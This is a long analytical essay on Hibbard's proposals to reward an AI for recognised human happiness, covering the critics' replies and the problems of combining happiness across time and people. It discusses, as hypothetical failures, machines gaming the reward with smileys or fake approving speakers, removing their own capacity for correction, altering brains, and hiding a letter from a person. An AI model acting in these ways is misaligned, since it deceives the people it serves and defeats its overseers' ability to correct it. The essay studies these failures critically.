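In his public reply of 2006, Hibbard argued that the scenario contradicted itself because Yudkowsky assumed an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. He added that even a simple network can learn that difference, and that face-recognition systems were already picking out individuals in surveillance video. By the time anyone could build a superintelligence, he argued, builders would have recognisers more accurate than people.

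The two assumptions contradict each other only if the same intelligence does the planning and the recognising. In the 2001 design it doesn't, because the recogniser stays frozen while the rest of the system becomes superintelligent. The planner could know everything about how a mannequin works, including that it feels nothing, while the recogniser kept giving it a high score. Yudkowsky also argued from Hibbard's own premise that if a superintelligence would never confuse smiles with happiness, then a machine rewarded for smiles will know exactly what it is being rewarded for, and will pursue smiles. Hibbard's remark about timing is stronger, since the builders could wait for an excellent recogniser instead of installing an early, crude one.

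Hibbard next complained that Yudkowsky had refuted an algorithm Hibbard never proposed. He had not suggested using networks like the army's. On 15 June he explained that reinforcement learning is a statement of a problem, which many classes of algorithm might solve. His examples were evolution, in which survival and reproduction reinforce mutations, and science, in which successful predictions reinforce theories. He believed that human brains were a third example, running on algorithms nobody yet knew. To condemn the whole approach, Yudkowsky would have to show that every such algorithm fails. Hibbard had already asked him whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or of friendliness, and argued that a machine that fails at intelligence threatens no one.

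Yudkowsky answered that Hibbard had not shown any algorithm without the fault. By the same reasoning, he wrote, he could say that Friendly AI needs only a computer program and leave the implementers to work out which one. He also said that a neural network of "galactic size" would have made the same mistake about the tanks, because the problem was in the examples. Hibbard is right about the meaning of "reinforcement learning", and it was unfair to tie him to one kind of network. But any algorithm that learns "happy human" from examples has to extend the category to cases outside them.

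Hibbard's best reply is that we all learned the word "human" from a limited number of cases, yet we agree about nearly every new one. The human brain, at least, can therefore extend the category as people want. Hibbard saw no reason why a machine couldn't do the same if it learned classifications by being rewarded for agreeing with humans. He accepted that people disagree about ambiguous cases and claimed only that the AI would follow the consensus where one exists. People agree, he wrote, that a tiny molecular smiley is not a human. He also adopted Yudkowsky's suggested wording, that the machine should "classify in the same way humans do", in place of his own phrase about recognising people accurately.

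That is true, and it deals with the smiley if the machine has really learned the consensus, but it doesn't help with cases on which no consensus exists yet. *Magical Categories* gives the example of Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American whose family fought in court over whether to end her life support. A machine trained on living and dead people in ancient Greece would learn nothing that could decide her case, because nobody there was kept alive in that condition. A superintelligence would produce new kinds of borderline case much faster than medicine does, and it would have to act on some of them before people had finished debating them.

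### Speakers that say "yes"

In 2006 Hibbard defended his later design, in which people's agreement keeps correcting the recogniser. Yudkowsky applied his objection to the agreement itself. In his message of 12 June, he said that the machine could now manufacture "tiny molecular speakers" chirping "Yes! Good job!", since these would count as agreement just as smileys had counted as happiness. In *Magical Categories* he pictured it making vast numbers of things that resemble programmers and having them declare that hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make, are happy.

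The change helps more than Yudkowsky acknowledged. Only people the machine already recognises can correct it, so a speaker's "yes" doesn't count until the machine recognises the speaker as human, and Ruth and her neighbours would tell it that the speaker isn't. The plan can work only if the recogniser mistakes speakers for humans before anybody has had a chance to correct it.

A machine that plans with a world model scores imagined futures, and nobody has labelled the objects in them. If the recogniser mistakes an imagined loudspeaker for a happy person, the machine has a reason to build loudspeakers, and people can correct it only after the loudspeakers exist. Yudkowsky wrote that by then people's "frantic frowns" would be outweighed. Eight billion people against a quintillion loudspeakers would have less than one vote in a hundred million.

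The builders could make the machine describe any new kind of object and wait for people's verdict before counting it. Hibbard didn't propose such a rule, though it would suit his idea of learning from consensus. The machine might also have an incentive to evade it. Soares describes a system that gives a high rating to a world full of animatronics, robotic puppets that imitate happy people. The system predicts that more training would lower this rating and lead it to build fewer animatronics. It also predicts that it could remove the part of itself that learns from training, and this action scores well by its current ratings. Soares concludes that builders must make such actions score badly from the start. He mentions preliminary work on this problem, called corrigibility, but says that no complete proposal existed.

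Hibbard never claimed certainty, and he told Yudkowsky on 15 June that he didn't think anyone could prove a machine would stay friendly forever, so "more likely" was about the best anyone could do. He also said he would intervene if someone tried to build a superintelligence based on the 2001 paper.

### Why a machine would prefer the copies

A mistake about smileys would hardly matter if the machine met them only by accident, but Soares explains why it would seek them out. He pictures possible worlds arranged along three axes: how many human-shaped objects appear happy, how large those objects are on average, and how much they matter morally. Almost all human experience comes from one small region, as do the examples used to train a recogniser. The objects in that region are about two metres tall and matter as people do. But the worlds with the most happy-looking objects lie far outside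 it, because small objects take fewer resources to make, and the smallest things that can imitate happiness have little moral worth.

A machine with 60 kilograms of material can make one happy-looking object weighing 60 kilograms or 60,000 weighing one gram each. If its reward is the same for each object regardless of size, it will shrink the objects whenever that lets it make more. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's more general point that a system optimising some variables will often push the ones left out of its objective to extreme values.

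Soares's example assumes that the machine maximizes the number of happy faces. Hibbard had asked his critics to assume a reward that combined people's happiness in a way that gave no incentive simply to increase numbers, such as by averaging. But averaging alone wouldn't remove the incentive to make copies of a happy figure. If every person scores 6 out of 10 and the machine adds nine figures per person, each scoring 10, the average rises to 9.6.

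Soares argues that if the builders forbid each bad outcome, for example by requiring real humans instead of puppets, the machine will still search for the highest score and use the nearest method still allowed, which might be to work directly on people's brains. He cites a real case in which a search found a method nobody had considered. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would produce a regular oscillation. Instead of building an oscillator, the algorithm used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. In a simulation limited to the features people thought relevant, it would have had to find a real oscillator.

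Soares isn't quite right when he says in a footnote that Hibbard acknowledged "this flaw" in 2012. Hibbard admitted a different flaw then, that the machine could raise its reward by modifying people.

Soares would like the machine to identify questions its examples leave open and ask about them. A recogniser trained only on real people could report that its examples included no happy-looking object without a brain, and the builders could label that case. But it is hard to decide which gaps matter. He imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation, and asks about brains only long after the programmers have lost interest.

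He adds that the machine's categories can stop matching anything when its world model improves, a problem Hibbard and Yudkowsky didn't discuss in 2006. Suppose programmers train a machine to make diamond by labelling examples according to how many carbon atoms are bonded to four others. The machine then adopts a better physics, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. If its definition of carbon refers to an atom in the old model, it may find no carbon anywhere. A recogniser that relies on the world model's idea of a person could fail to find people in the same way, even if every label it received was correct.

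### Knowing and caring

Soares argues that a superintelligence might realise that nobody wanted mannequins, as many people feel it surely would, and still have no motive to do what its builders intended. In the same way, humans understand that natural selection gave them sexual pleasure because it led to reproduction, but they don't conclude that contraception is wrong.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave this position its slogan in the title of his 2013 essay *The Genie Knows, But Doesn't Care*. He argued that a machine smart enough to be dangerous may well be smart enough to work out how to make itself safe, but it will use that ability only if its programmers have already made it care about safety. They have to do this before the machine becomes too fast or complicated to control.

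The familiar comparison of AI to a genie doesn't fit Hibbard's machine very well. *AIs as Modern Genies* puts AI in a long line of stories, including the sorcerer's apprentice and the golem of Prague, in which a creature grants a wish exactly as worded and the wisher regrets it. Hibbard relied on examples instead of worded instructions. He also wanted to make the machine care about human values before it became superintelligent, by making the recogniser's output its reward, rather than hope that a finished superintelligence would discover those values and then decide to care about them. Hibbard had therefore already tried to heed Bensinger's warning, but it remained uncertain whether a recogniser trained that early would have learned the right category.

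Richard Loosemore, then at Wells College, thought the warnings were incoherent. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he sided with Hibbard about the smileys and found it odd to call a machine superintelligent when its plans would make us doubt a person's sanity. He proposed adding code that compares the machine's motives with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered something like this and warned that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine ordered to check before acting would rewire anyone's brain without checking first.

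A rule that the machine must ask first is different from a goal of hearing "yes", and Yudkowsky's example concerns only the goal. But someone would have to write that rule and ensure that a very capable planner could not get around it. Hibbard's design contains only a reward to be maximised, so a "yes" would be one more thing for the machine to produce.

Loosemore's main charge was that the doomsday scenarios rest on a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", in which the imagined machine reaches a conclusion and refuses to consider that its reasoning might be faulty, even when its engineers protest. He thought any intelligent system would take the protest seriously, because it would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities uncertain and its searches incomplete. But a machine can doubt its beliefs without doubting its reward. If engineers tell Ruth's machine that mannequins aren't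 happy, a machine that doubts its beliefs will check whether it has misread the recogniser's score and find that it hasn't. The score is the standard by which it judges plans, and it didn't arrive at that standard by reasoning. For the protest to count against the standard itself, the builders would have to design the machine to be uncertain about what it should value and to treat people's objections as evidence.

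Loosemore thought his opponents were imagining logical machines with explicit goals, and he pointed out that nobody had ever built one with general intelligence. He preferred systems in which many weak constraints settle together and motives are spread through the whole system, and he cited the world's roughly seven billion people as working examples. He expected such machines to take much more context into account and not to depend on a single statement of the goal. This is a reason to expect a different design to behave differently, but it doesn't help with a machine whose behaviour is governed by a single number.

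In the paper's abstract, Loosemore predicts that an unstable AI would detect the contradiction in its design and modify itself to become safe. He is less sure in the online version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, where he writes that it would become "(probably) safer". A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the smileys and the drugged humans were only illustrations. The worry is about failures that designers haven't thought of, since they can probably guard against the ones they have.

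### What language models have changed

*Magical Categories* takes its title from what Yudkowsky saw as Hibbard's mistake of treating a simple word such as "happiness" as if it could convey everything people want from an AI. He mockingly compared the idea to making a chess player by showing a neural network winning and losing sequences of moves. People in the 1950s had thought AI might be that easy, he wrote, but it turned out not to be.

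By 2024 readers were pointing out that this had aged badly, since the leading chess program, Stockfish, now uses a neural network to judge positions. In Go, one of the networks in DeepMind's AlphaGo won 85 per cent of its games against a strong conventional program without looking ahead. It had learned from human games and then from playing against itself. The complete AlphaGo did search ahead, so Yudkowsky's defenders can say that pattern-learning alone was not enough for the best play. Either way, games are a favourable case because their rules determine who has won, even from a position that nobody has ever seen. The program can therefore always get a correct label, but no such rule determines whether a new sort of object is happy.

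Language models are a more serious challenge to the essay, because they learned ordinary human categories from text without anyone defining them. One critic asked a model about the tiny molecular smileys and got the right answer. Yudkowsky had written that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", by which he meant conveying categories like "good" that no training set could fully mark out. If a model that is still weak in many other ways has already learned a fair approximation of "happy human", that part of the problem looks easier than he expected in 2008.

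Yudkowsky's defenders reply that the test doesn't show whether a model cares about happiness. A model trained to give answers that people rate highly would reject the smileys either way. They add that the institute's circle always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and feared only that it wouldn't act on them. This describes Bensinger's essay fairly, but is less accurate for *Magical Categories*, which says plainly that communicating the category is the hard part. One defender granted that Yudkowsky, like most people, had probably been surprised by how well the models of 2022 learned fuzzy concepts, but still doubted that models would understand goodness well enough while people could change the models' goals.

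The useful experiment for Hibbard's design is to make a language model the recogniser and let another system optimise against it. Wang and colleagues came close to this with their simulated person. Their trained model was weak in ordinary chat, but a faulty recogniser may not fully explain this, because ordinary chat also requires skills that the reward never covered. The model could also only write replies, whereas Yudkowsky described a system that builds a new kind of object, which the recogniser then misjudges.

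The smiling cats that Jaques and colleagues' program learned to draw resemble his example. The program worked from predicted reactions, so a more powerful one could have searched for drawings that the predictor wrongly rated as pleasing. Jaques and colleagues' program could only vary its sketches, and real viewers did like the smiles.

Some researchers now accept Yudkowsky's argument about powerful optimisers and conclude that nobody should build one. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* grants that alien motives, or even slightly flawed human ones, are a problem in a system that pursues long-term goals extremely hard. It proposes building AI systems that follow instructions in safe ways, and argues that this leaves much more room for error. A system asked to take Ruth for a walk can have a vague idea of happiness and still do no harm. Hibbard's design leaves no such room for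 error, because he wanted the machine to pursue happiness everywhere and over the longest term it could predict.

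## How happiness would be measured over time and combined across people

Even a perfect recogniser would measure only how happy each person is at a given moment. To choose between plans, the machine has to combine billions of these readings, spread over many years, into one reward. In the 2001 column, Hibbard wrote that the machine should care for people as a mother cares for her children, valuing each child and putting her energy where it is needed, but he did not explain how to achieve this. By 2008 he had added several rules, most of them a sentence or two long, to prevent the machine from scoring well in perverse ways.

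| Rule | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|
| Don't just maximise average happiness | The machine gains when unhappy people die |
| Weight long-term satisfaction above immediate pleasure | The machine panders to people and leaves them unhappy later |
| Weight unhappiness more than happiness | The machine serves contented people and neglects miserable ones |
| Keep counting the dead, at the lowest possible score | The machine kills people it can't cheer up |
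| Give no reward for changing the number of people | The machine multiplies people, or thins them out, to raise its score |
| Add computing power only if that raises human happiness | The machine takes resources that people need |

In those years he never combined the rules in an equation. As late as December 2005, Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, asked only for "some formula" that would merge everyone's happiness into one value. The following formula is a reconstruction from his rules, and the arithmetic after it isn't his either:

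R = Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sup>t</sup> · A<sub>t</sub>

A<sub>t</sub> = (1/N<sub>t</sub>) · Σ<sub>i</sub> w(s<sub>i,t</sub>)

- R is the total reward the machine expects from a plan.
- t is the number of years from now, and γ is the discount factor.
- s<sub>i,t</sub> is the life satisfaction of person i in year t, on a scale from −10 to 10. A dead person scores −10.
- w is the extra weight on unhappiness. It leaves positive scores alone and multiplies negative ones by some number k greater than 1.
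- N<sub>t</sub> is the number of people on the machine's list in year t, living and dead, so A<sub>t</sub> is an average over all of them.

The average follows the suggestion Hibbard made to his critics in June 2006. It doesn't contradict his 2001 warning about averages, because the rule about the dead should keep the machine from gaining when unhappy people die.

### Weighing the present against the future

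Hibbard's concern about short-term pleasure draws partly on the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who observed that people who chase immediate pleasure don't find happiness, while people whose lives have a purpose beyond their own pleasure do. In the 2005 essay, Hibbard put this in terms of reinforcement learning, saying that pleasure-seekers give too much weight to early rewards and have inaccurate models of what will make them happy later. A machine would need a high discount factor to avoid the first mistake and a good world model to avoid the second.

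Suppose a pleasure adds 5 to Ruth's happiness now but subtracts 1 a year for the next 20 years. Its score is 5 − (γ + γ² + … + γ<sup>20</sup>), where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.5, the discounted losses add up to almost exactly 1, so the score is about +4 and the machine provides the pleasure. If γ is 0.99, they add up to about 18, so the score is about −13 and the machine withholds it. The score changes from positive to negative when γ is roughly 0.84.

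These figures assume that the machine discounts once a year. If it applied a factor of 0.99 every day, happiness a year away would count for less than 3 per cent of happiness today, so a machine with an apparently patient setting would be very short-sighted. A rule requiring a discount factor "close to 1" would therefore also have to specify the time step.

With a discount factor of 0.99 a year, about 60 per cent of the weight falls on happiness more than 50 years away. Hibbard warned in 2005 that small errors grow quickly in forecasts of complex systems, and that minds are especially hard to forecast. A machine that gives the distant future this much weight can allow for the difficulty by assigning probabilities that reflect its uncertainty, but if its long-range forecasts are biased, the bias will dominate its decisions.

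A high discount factor also doesn't rule out a pleasure that causes no later harm. If a drug kept Ruth euphoric for life, it would score well under any discount factor. Hibbard therefore also needed the other half of his rule, which scores long-term life satisfaction. In 2006 a critic on SL4 replied that permanently stimulated pleasure centres would be long-term satisfaction, and Hibbard answered that most people wouldn't recognise them as such. Discounting can't settle that argument, because the dispute is about what the score should measure.

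### More computing power

The rule about computing power also involves a trade-off between present and future. The 2004 design gives the machine a separate reward for accurate predictions. More hardware usually improves predictions, so the machine might take electricity or land from people to run more of it. Hibbard therefore proposed that machines add computing power only when their world models predict that the improved accuracy will bring a net increase in human happiness.

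The rule puts accuracy below happiness in the machine's priorities, as Hibbard intended, but it still lets the machine reduce people's happiness for a time to improve its predictions. For example, a machine might take over part of a town's power supply, lowering each resident's happiness by 2 units a year for three years, after which better predictions raise it by 1 unit a year for 20 years. At a discount factor of 0.5 the plan scores about −3 per person, and at 0.99 it scores about +12. A higher discount factor gives more weight to later happiness, so it lets the machine impose larger losses now in return for later benefits.

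The machine also has to estimate the benefits of expanding with the same world model that the expansion is meant to improve. If the model overestimates the value of better predictions, the machine will approve its own expansion by mistake. In 2008 Hibbard changed the test to the happiness "of others", so that a machine or an enhanced human mind couldn't count its own satisfaction. The machine still makes the estimate itself under the revised test.

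### Comparing one person with another

An average makes sense only if one person's 6 represents about the same happiness as another's. Suppose Ruth is reserved and her recorded scores run from −2 to 2, while her expressive sister's run from −8 to 8. When they want different things, the sister has up to four times as much influence on the average, even if both care equally about the outcome. Stretching both ranges to the full scale would give them equal influence, but it would also record the worst day of a very easy life as agony.

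In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard admits that nobody has a rigorous basis for adding up different people's values. He thinks builders have to do it anyway, because a machine that can't combine values can serve only one person, who would become a dictator. He would limit everyone's values to a range from 0 to 1, which he compares to "one person, one vote". This caps each person's influence, although someone who gives every outcome the same value has none. He also expects averaging over many people to cancel some of the inconsistency in each person's judgements. As with the recogniser, an error that everyone shares would remain.

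### Counting the dead

Three people with scores of 6, 4 and −8 have an average score of 0.67. If the third person dies and the machine drops her from the list, the average rises to 5. Hibbard worried about this incentive in 2001. If the machine instead keeps her on the list at −10, as he proposed in the 2004 paper, the average falls to 0. The table compares this with two other ways of combining the scores.

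| Way of combining the scores | All three alive | Third dies and is dropped | Third dies and counts as −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.67 | 5 | 0 |
| Average with unhappiness counted double | −2 | 5 | −3.33 |
| Score of the worst-off person | −8 | 4 | −10 |

In every row, the machine gains from the death if it stops counting the dead person and loses if it keeps counting her. The rule therefore does what Hibbard wanted in the simplest case, where nothing else changes.

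However, it only attaches a penalty to death, and the penalty is smallest for the people who most need protection. The death of the person at −8 lowers the plain average by 0.67, while the death of the person at 6 would lower it by 5.33. If the death of the person at −8 made the other two happier by 1.5 each, perhaps because they no longer had to look after her, the average would rise from 0.67 to 1 and the machine would favour the death. Counting unhappiness double would prevent this, but not if the other two each gained 2.5.

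Death would not lower the score of someone already at −10. The builders could solve this by scoring death below the worst life, but they would then be ruling that nobody is ever better off dead. A machine built that way would keep a dying patient alive in great pain against her wishes. Hibbard's own rule has the same effect in milder cases, since he wanted such machines always to treat death as something to avoid. He mentioned in 2005 that euthanasia is a matter of political debate, and his rule clearly takes the side against it.

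### Serving the worst off

In the 2005 essay, Hibbard went beyond giving unhappiness extra weight and proposed that machines should try to maximise the happiness of the least happy people, a principle he took from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked what rules people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would have in it. He argued that, once everyone had equal basic liberties, they would accept inequalities only if these benefited the worst off. Philosophers and economists call the general idea maximin, because it maximises the minimum.

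Hibbard gave two reasons for borrowing Rawls's principle, and neither is very strong. He argued that we don't know what the world will be like after machines start designing ever more intelligent machines, so a principle chosen in ignorance seems suitable. But Rawls's veil hides which person you will be, which is different from not knowing what the future holds. Hibbard also cited research showing that extra wealth adds less to people's happiness the richer they are. This is a good reason to give money to the poor, but a machine that maximised average happiness would do that anyway, because the same money adds more to their happiness. The research doesn't show that the happiness of unhappy people should count for more.

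Rawls was also concerned with a society's basic institutions and with disadvantaged groups. Hibbard applied the principle to individual happiness, so the person whose happiness determines the machine's reward may be unhappy for reasons that have nothing to do with justice.

The economist John Harsanyi used a similar veil to reach the opposite conclusion. He argued that if you have an equal chance of being anyone, you should choose the society with the highest average. Harsanyi would pick a society with scores of 6, 4 and −8 over one where all three people are at 0, because the first has an average of 0.67. Applying Rawls's principle to the same scores favors the second society, because its worst-off person is at 0 rather than −8. Rawls didn't accept that people behind the veil should assume equal chances. *Computability, Complexity, Consistency and Controllability* (2021) points out that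 assumptions about risk and equal probabilities also affect how engineers design algorithms. Someone would have to settle these assumptions before deciding whether Hibbard's machine should maximize the average or the minimum.

A worse problem arises if the machine's reward depends only on the least happy person and the dead still count at −10. The first death fixes the minimum at −10 permanently. Nothing the machine does for the living can then change its reward, so the reward no longer favors any action over another. About two people die every second worldwide, so this would happen almost as soon as the machine was switched on.

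The 2005 essay sets out both rules within a few paragraphs and doesn't mention the conflict. Hibbard noticed it later. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* he considers the case where the person with the lowest value is about to die. If the machine keeps counting that person at the minimum value, or at their last value while alive, raising the reward becomes difficult or impossible. If it drops the person or gives them a higher value, it may have a reason to cause the death. He gives this as one of his reasons for rejecting maximin.

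In 2005 Hibbard worried instead about people who are inconsolably unhappy because of physical or mental illness. The machine might get a higher reward if they died, so he included the rule about the dead. Under Rawls's principle, the machine might also devote all its effort to them. Suppose one man is at −9 and nothing can help him. The machine's reward is −9 whether everyone else is at 9 or at −8, so helping the others would not increase it. If the machine could raise him to −8.99 by using most of the world's resources, it would do so.

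Hibbard wrote that this distortion "should be avoided" but offered no rule for avoiding it. He hoped that a superintelligence could console anyone who was unhappy. Even if it could, the easiest way might be to alter people's brains.

Economists have a partial fix called leximin. When two plans are equally good for the worst-off person, the machine compares them for the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. The dead would all tie at −10, so the machine would go on to help the unhappiest living person. But it would still sacrifice everyone else for a tiny improvement in the life of the man at −9. Hibbard's design also requires a single number, and no single number can express this ordering on a continuous scale, though the machine could get around that by rounding its scores.

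### Extra weight on unhappiness

His other approach, in the 2004 paper, the 2006 message and the 2008 article, only gives unhappiness more weight. This is much closer to prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but that large enough benefits to better-off people can still outweigh it. The machine then has some reason to help everyone, even if one person remains inconsolable.

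The change also gives up a protection that Hibbard continued to claim. In 2005 he said that serving the least happy would prevent a tyranny of the majority, in which most people want to oppress a minority, and in 2008 he said the same of the extra weight on unhappiness. The claim is reasonable for maximin, but any fixed weight fails if the majority is large enough. Suppose 99 contented people each gain 1 by oppressing one person, whose score falls from 4 to −8. The machine will permit this unless it counts unhappiness about 12 times as heavily as happiness. With 999 people in the majority, the weight would have to be about 124.

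A single multiplier for negative scores is also a crude form of priority, because it gives the machine as much credit for raising someone from −2 to −1 as for raising someone from −9 to −8. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard replaced it with a smooth curve that rises steeply at low values and flattens at high ones. He didn't choose a particular curve, but the square root has the right shape. With the square root, on his scale from 0 to 1, raising someone from 0.1 to 0.2 adds about 0.13 to the total before averaging, while raising someone from 0.8 to 0.9 adds about 0.05. In the later book, he compared the curve to progressive taxation and acknowledged that the protection of minorities depends on which curve the builders choose.

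A theorem of Harsanyi's counts against both versions. Suppose that everyone's preferences among gambles, and the machine's, meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and that the machine prefers one option to another whenever everyone does. Harsanyi proved that the machine must then maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, so it can't apply a further curve or penalty to them before adding them up.

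Two people can either both stay at 0 or toss a coin that leaves the winner at 8 and the loser at −6. If these numbers are their utilities, each has an expected utility of 1 from the toss and so prefers it. A machine that counts unhappiness double scores the toss at (8 − 12)/2, or −2, and rejects it, even though both people want it. The essay *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to a Friendly AI and warns that if anything can go "horribly wrong" under some other rule, then something will. It also answers readers who want the machine to value equality, arguing that equality is good only for some further reason. Harsanyi's defenders usually say that people's own utilities already reflect their dislike of risk, so an extra penalty counts it twice.

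Someone who shares Hibbard's view can reply that after the toss there will be a real person at −6, and that it's no comfort to her that she might have won. The theorem also applies to utilities that represent people's choices among gambles, whereas Hibbard's recogniser would measure satisfaction, and the two scales may not match. This seems a fair defence of giving priority to the unhappy, but it leaves open how much priority the builders should give. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, called his curve "a hack" and said there seemed to be no good theoretical answers.

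### Changing the number of people

If the machine added scores up instead of averaging them, 100 people at 1 would count for more than 10 people at 6. The machine would then have a reason to fill the world with people whose lives were barely satisfying. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this result the repugnant conclusion. Philosophers have debated it since the 1980s in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist.

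Averaging happiness avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it still rewards the machine for adding anyone who scores above the average, as with the copies of happy figures. This holds even if the new person is miserable. If two people are at −8, creating a third at −6 raises the average to −7.33. Philosophers regard this as one of the most serious objections to judging populations by their average happiness. It may seem unlikely to matter in practice, since most people's lives aren't that bad.

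Keeping the dead on the list lowers the average over time, because each birth eventually adds a −10. In a town of 100 people, all at 6, where everyone lives for 80 years and a newborn replaces each person who dies, the average starts at 6. After 80 years the list has 200 people, half of them dead, and the average is −2. After 800 years it has 1,100 people and the average is about −8.5, although the living are all still at 6.

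The machine's incentive to allow births changes as the average falls. If it could keep the original 100 alive indefinitely, it would have an incentive to prevent births, since a newborn at 6 wouldn't raise the average and would lower it after dying. Once the average has fallen to −8.5, a newcomer who spends 80 years at −7 raises it while alive and lowers it by a similar amount after death. At a discount factor of 0.99, those 80 years count for more than all later years combined, so the machine gains by creating this unhappy life. Counting unhappiness double increases the gain.

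This bad result comes from rules that each look sensible alone. The rule about the dead removes an incentive to kill, and averaging happiness instead of totaling it removes an incentive to increase the population. Together, the rules first discourage births and later reward creating unhappy people.

In 2012 Hibbard proposed counting only the people who exist when the machine begins to act. This stops the machine from creating new people who are easier to please. It also solves the problem of the accumulating dead, because the number of people counted no longer grows and a death that nobody can prevent lowers every plan's score equally. The proposal resembles what philosophers call a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone.

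The drawback is that people born later don't count. With a discount factor of 0.99 a year, 45 per cent of the weight falls more than 80 years ahead, when nearly everyone on the list will be dead unless the machine has greatly extended their lives. A machine meant to take the long view would then take the distant future into account only as far as people alive today care about it. Hibbard saw that humanity would change and suggested updating the list periodically, with the people already on it deciding by consensus whom to add.

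Hibbard also considered having the machine count any death it predicted at the lowest value while planning but, before choosing its next action, drop anyone who had actually died. He observed that this wouldn't give the machine a reason to kill, and it would stop the dead from accumulating in the calculation. He preferred to keep counting the dead because otherwise the machine would plan by one rule and then switch to another, which is inconsistent with maximising expected utility. A machine that could predict its own future behaviour might also foresee the removal and exploit it.

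No adjustment will remove all these difficulties. Philosophers have drawn up several short lists of conditions that most people find obvious, and proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy all the conditions on any one list, so any formula will give an answer that somebody finds appalling. Hibbard didn't claim to have found the right one. In 2004 he called the details of the reward "really political issues" and wanted an educated and involved public to settle them. That is a reasonable way to choose how much weight unhappiness deserves or whether death is always the worst outcome. But a majority could approve each of the 2005 rules separately and end up with a machine that loses all motivation at the first death, so the public would have to vote on the formula as a whole.

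## Whether happiness is the right thing to reward

Even with a perfect recogniser and a formula everyone had approved, the machine could give people lives they don't want. Suppose an old friend of Ruth's dies abroad and a letter brings the news. If the machine hides the letter, Ruth will go on thinking fondly of her friend and be slightly more contented for the rest of her life. But if asked, she would say she wants to know such things. A machine rewarded for her satisfaction would still hide the letter, however accurately it measured that satisfaction and however far ahead it looked.

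### Pleasure, satisfaction and living well

Hibbard's 2001 design responded to signs of happiness in general. By 2005 he had settled on long-term life satisfaction, as people themselves express it. He cited Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's review *On Happiness and Human Potentials* (2001), which divides psychological research on well-being into two traditions. The hedonic tradition defines well-being as pleasure and the absence of pain. The eudaimonic tradition, which goes back to Aristotle, defines it as living well, which means finding purpose and fully using one's abilities. Ryan and Deci belong to the eudaimonic tradition, and their theory is that people thrive on autonomy, competence and close relationships.

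Hibbard acknowledged the disagreement but thought that psychologists "are all looking for the causes of long-term life satisfaction". His description doesn't match the review. Hedonic researchers usually measure well-being by combining life satisfaction with good moods and a lack of bad ones, so Hibbard's target is one component of their measure. Eudaimonic researchers doubt that such reports can settle whether somebody is living well. Suppose Ruth gives up the Italian lessons she used to love and says she is perfectly content with television. Hibbard's machine would leave her watching television, and a hedonic measure would show no problem, though a eudaimonic measure might.

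Hibbard had a political reason for relying on people's own expressions of happiness. In 2002 he compared his design to democracy, which trusts people to be the best judges of their own interests. He repeated in 2008 that the builders could try to write a complex formula for well-being, but that letting each person express their own would respect freedom better. For example, Hibbard's machine would detect that a monk was satisfied and leave him alone, even though a formula that counted income and floor space would rate him as badly off.

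This is a real advantage, but the monk decides only whether his life is going well, and the machine decides what to do about it. Hibbard's machine takes something more like an opinion poll than a democratic vote, in which people choose between courses of action. Suppose Ruth wants to sell her house and move to Portugal, and the machine correctly predicts that she would be lonelier there. It gets more reward if it obstructs the sale. If she notices and resents the interference, her resentment lowers the reward. The machine therefore gives her freedom weight only to the extent that losing it would upset her, and an obstruction she never discovers does not lower its reward.

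People also adjust to their circumstances. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that those who live with lasting hardship or subordination learn to be satisfied with little, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to how well they are doing. The extra weight Hibbard gives to unhappiness wouldn't help them, because they don't register as unhappy.

### The experience machine

Durant Schoon, a member of the mailing lists, stated the objection in general terms in a May 2003 message that Hibbard keeps on his website. Schoon regarded happiness as a signal that a person has achieved a goal, not as the goal itself. Hibbard agreed that happiness is the signal in a human brain, but said that observing that signal is the goal in the machine's brain. He thought this tied the machine's values to human ones.

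Tying a machine's rewards to human happiness works only as well as the signal used to measure happiness. A manager whose pay depends on how pleased the owner is with the accounts can run the business well, or can make the accounts look better than they are. Schoon worried about tiny robots that would alter everyone's brain chemistry to keep them blissful. Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would learn that drugs don't make people happy in the long term, but this doesn't rule out a harmless drug that would keep someone euphoric for life.

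The philosopher Robert Nozick had already imagined a technology with no such side effects. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he described a machine that could give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes on your brain. You would believe it was all happening. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it. If he was right, something other than experience matters to them. Rewarding life satisfaction instead of pleasure would not avoid the problem, since a person in the tank could look back with deep contentment on a long, purposeful life that was entirely imaginary.

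Later experiments suggest that people refuse for several reasons. Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the story by asking students to imagine that they were already in the machine and could choose to leave. When told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay, but students split about evenly when told nothing about their real life or told that they were rich artists in Monaco. Much of the reluctance to plug in may therefore come from not wanting to give up a familiar life. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that people were more willing to take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences than to connect to a machine, and most willing to take a pill that improved how well they functioned.

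These results weaken Nozick's argument as evidence that experience can't be all that is good for us, but they help Hibbard's case less. His machine would use the same target for everyone, so if even half of humanity prefers a real life to a more satisfying imaginary one, it would be working against the wishes of billions of people. The popularity of the pill for functioning also suggests that many people want to live well in the eudaimonic sense.

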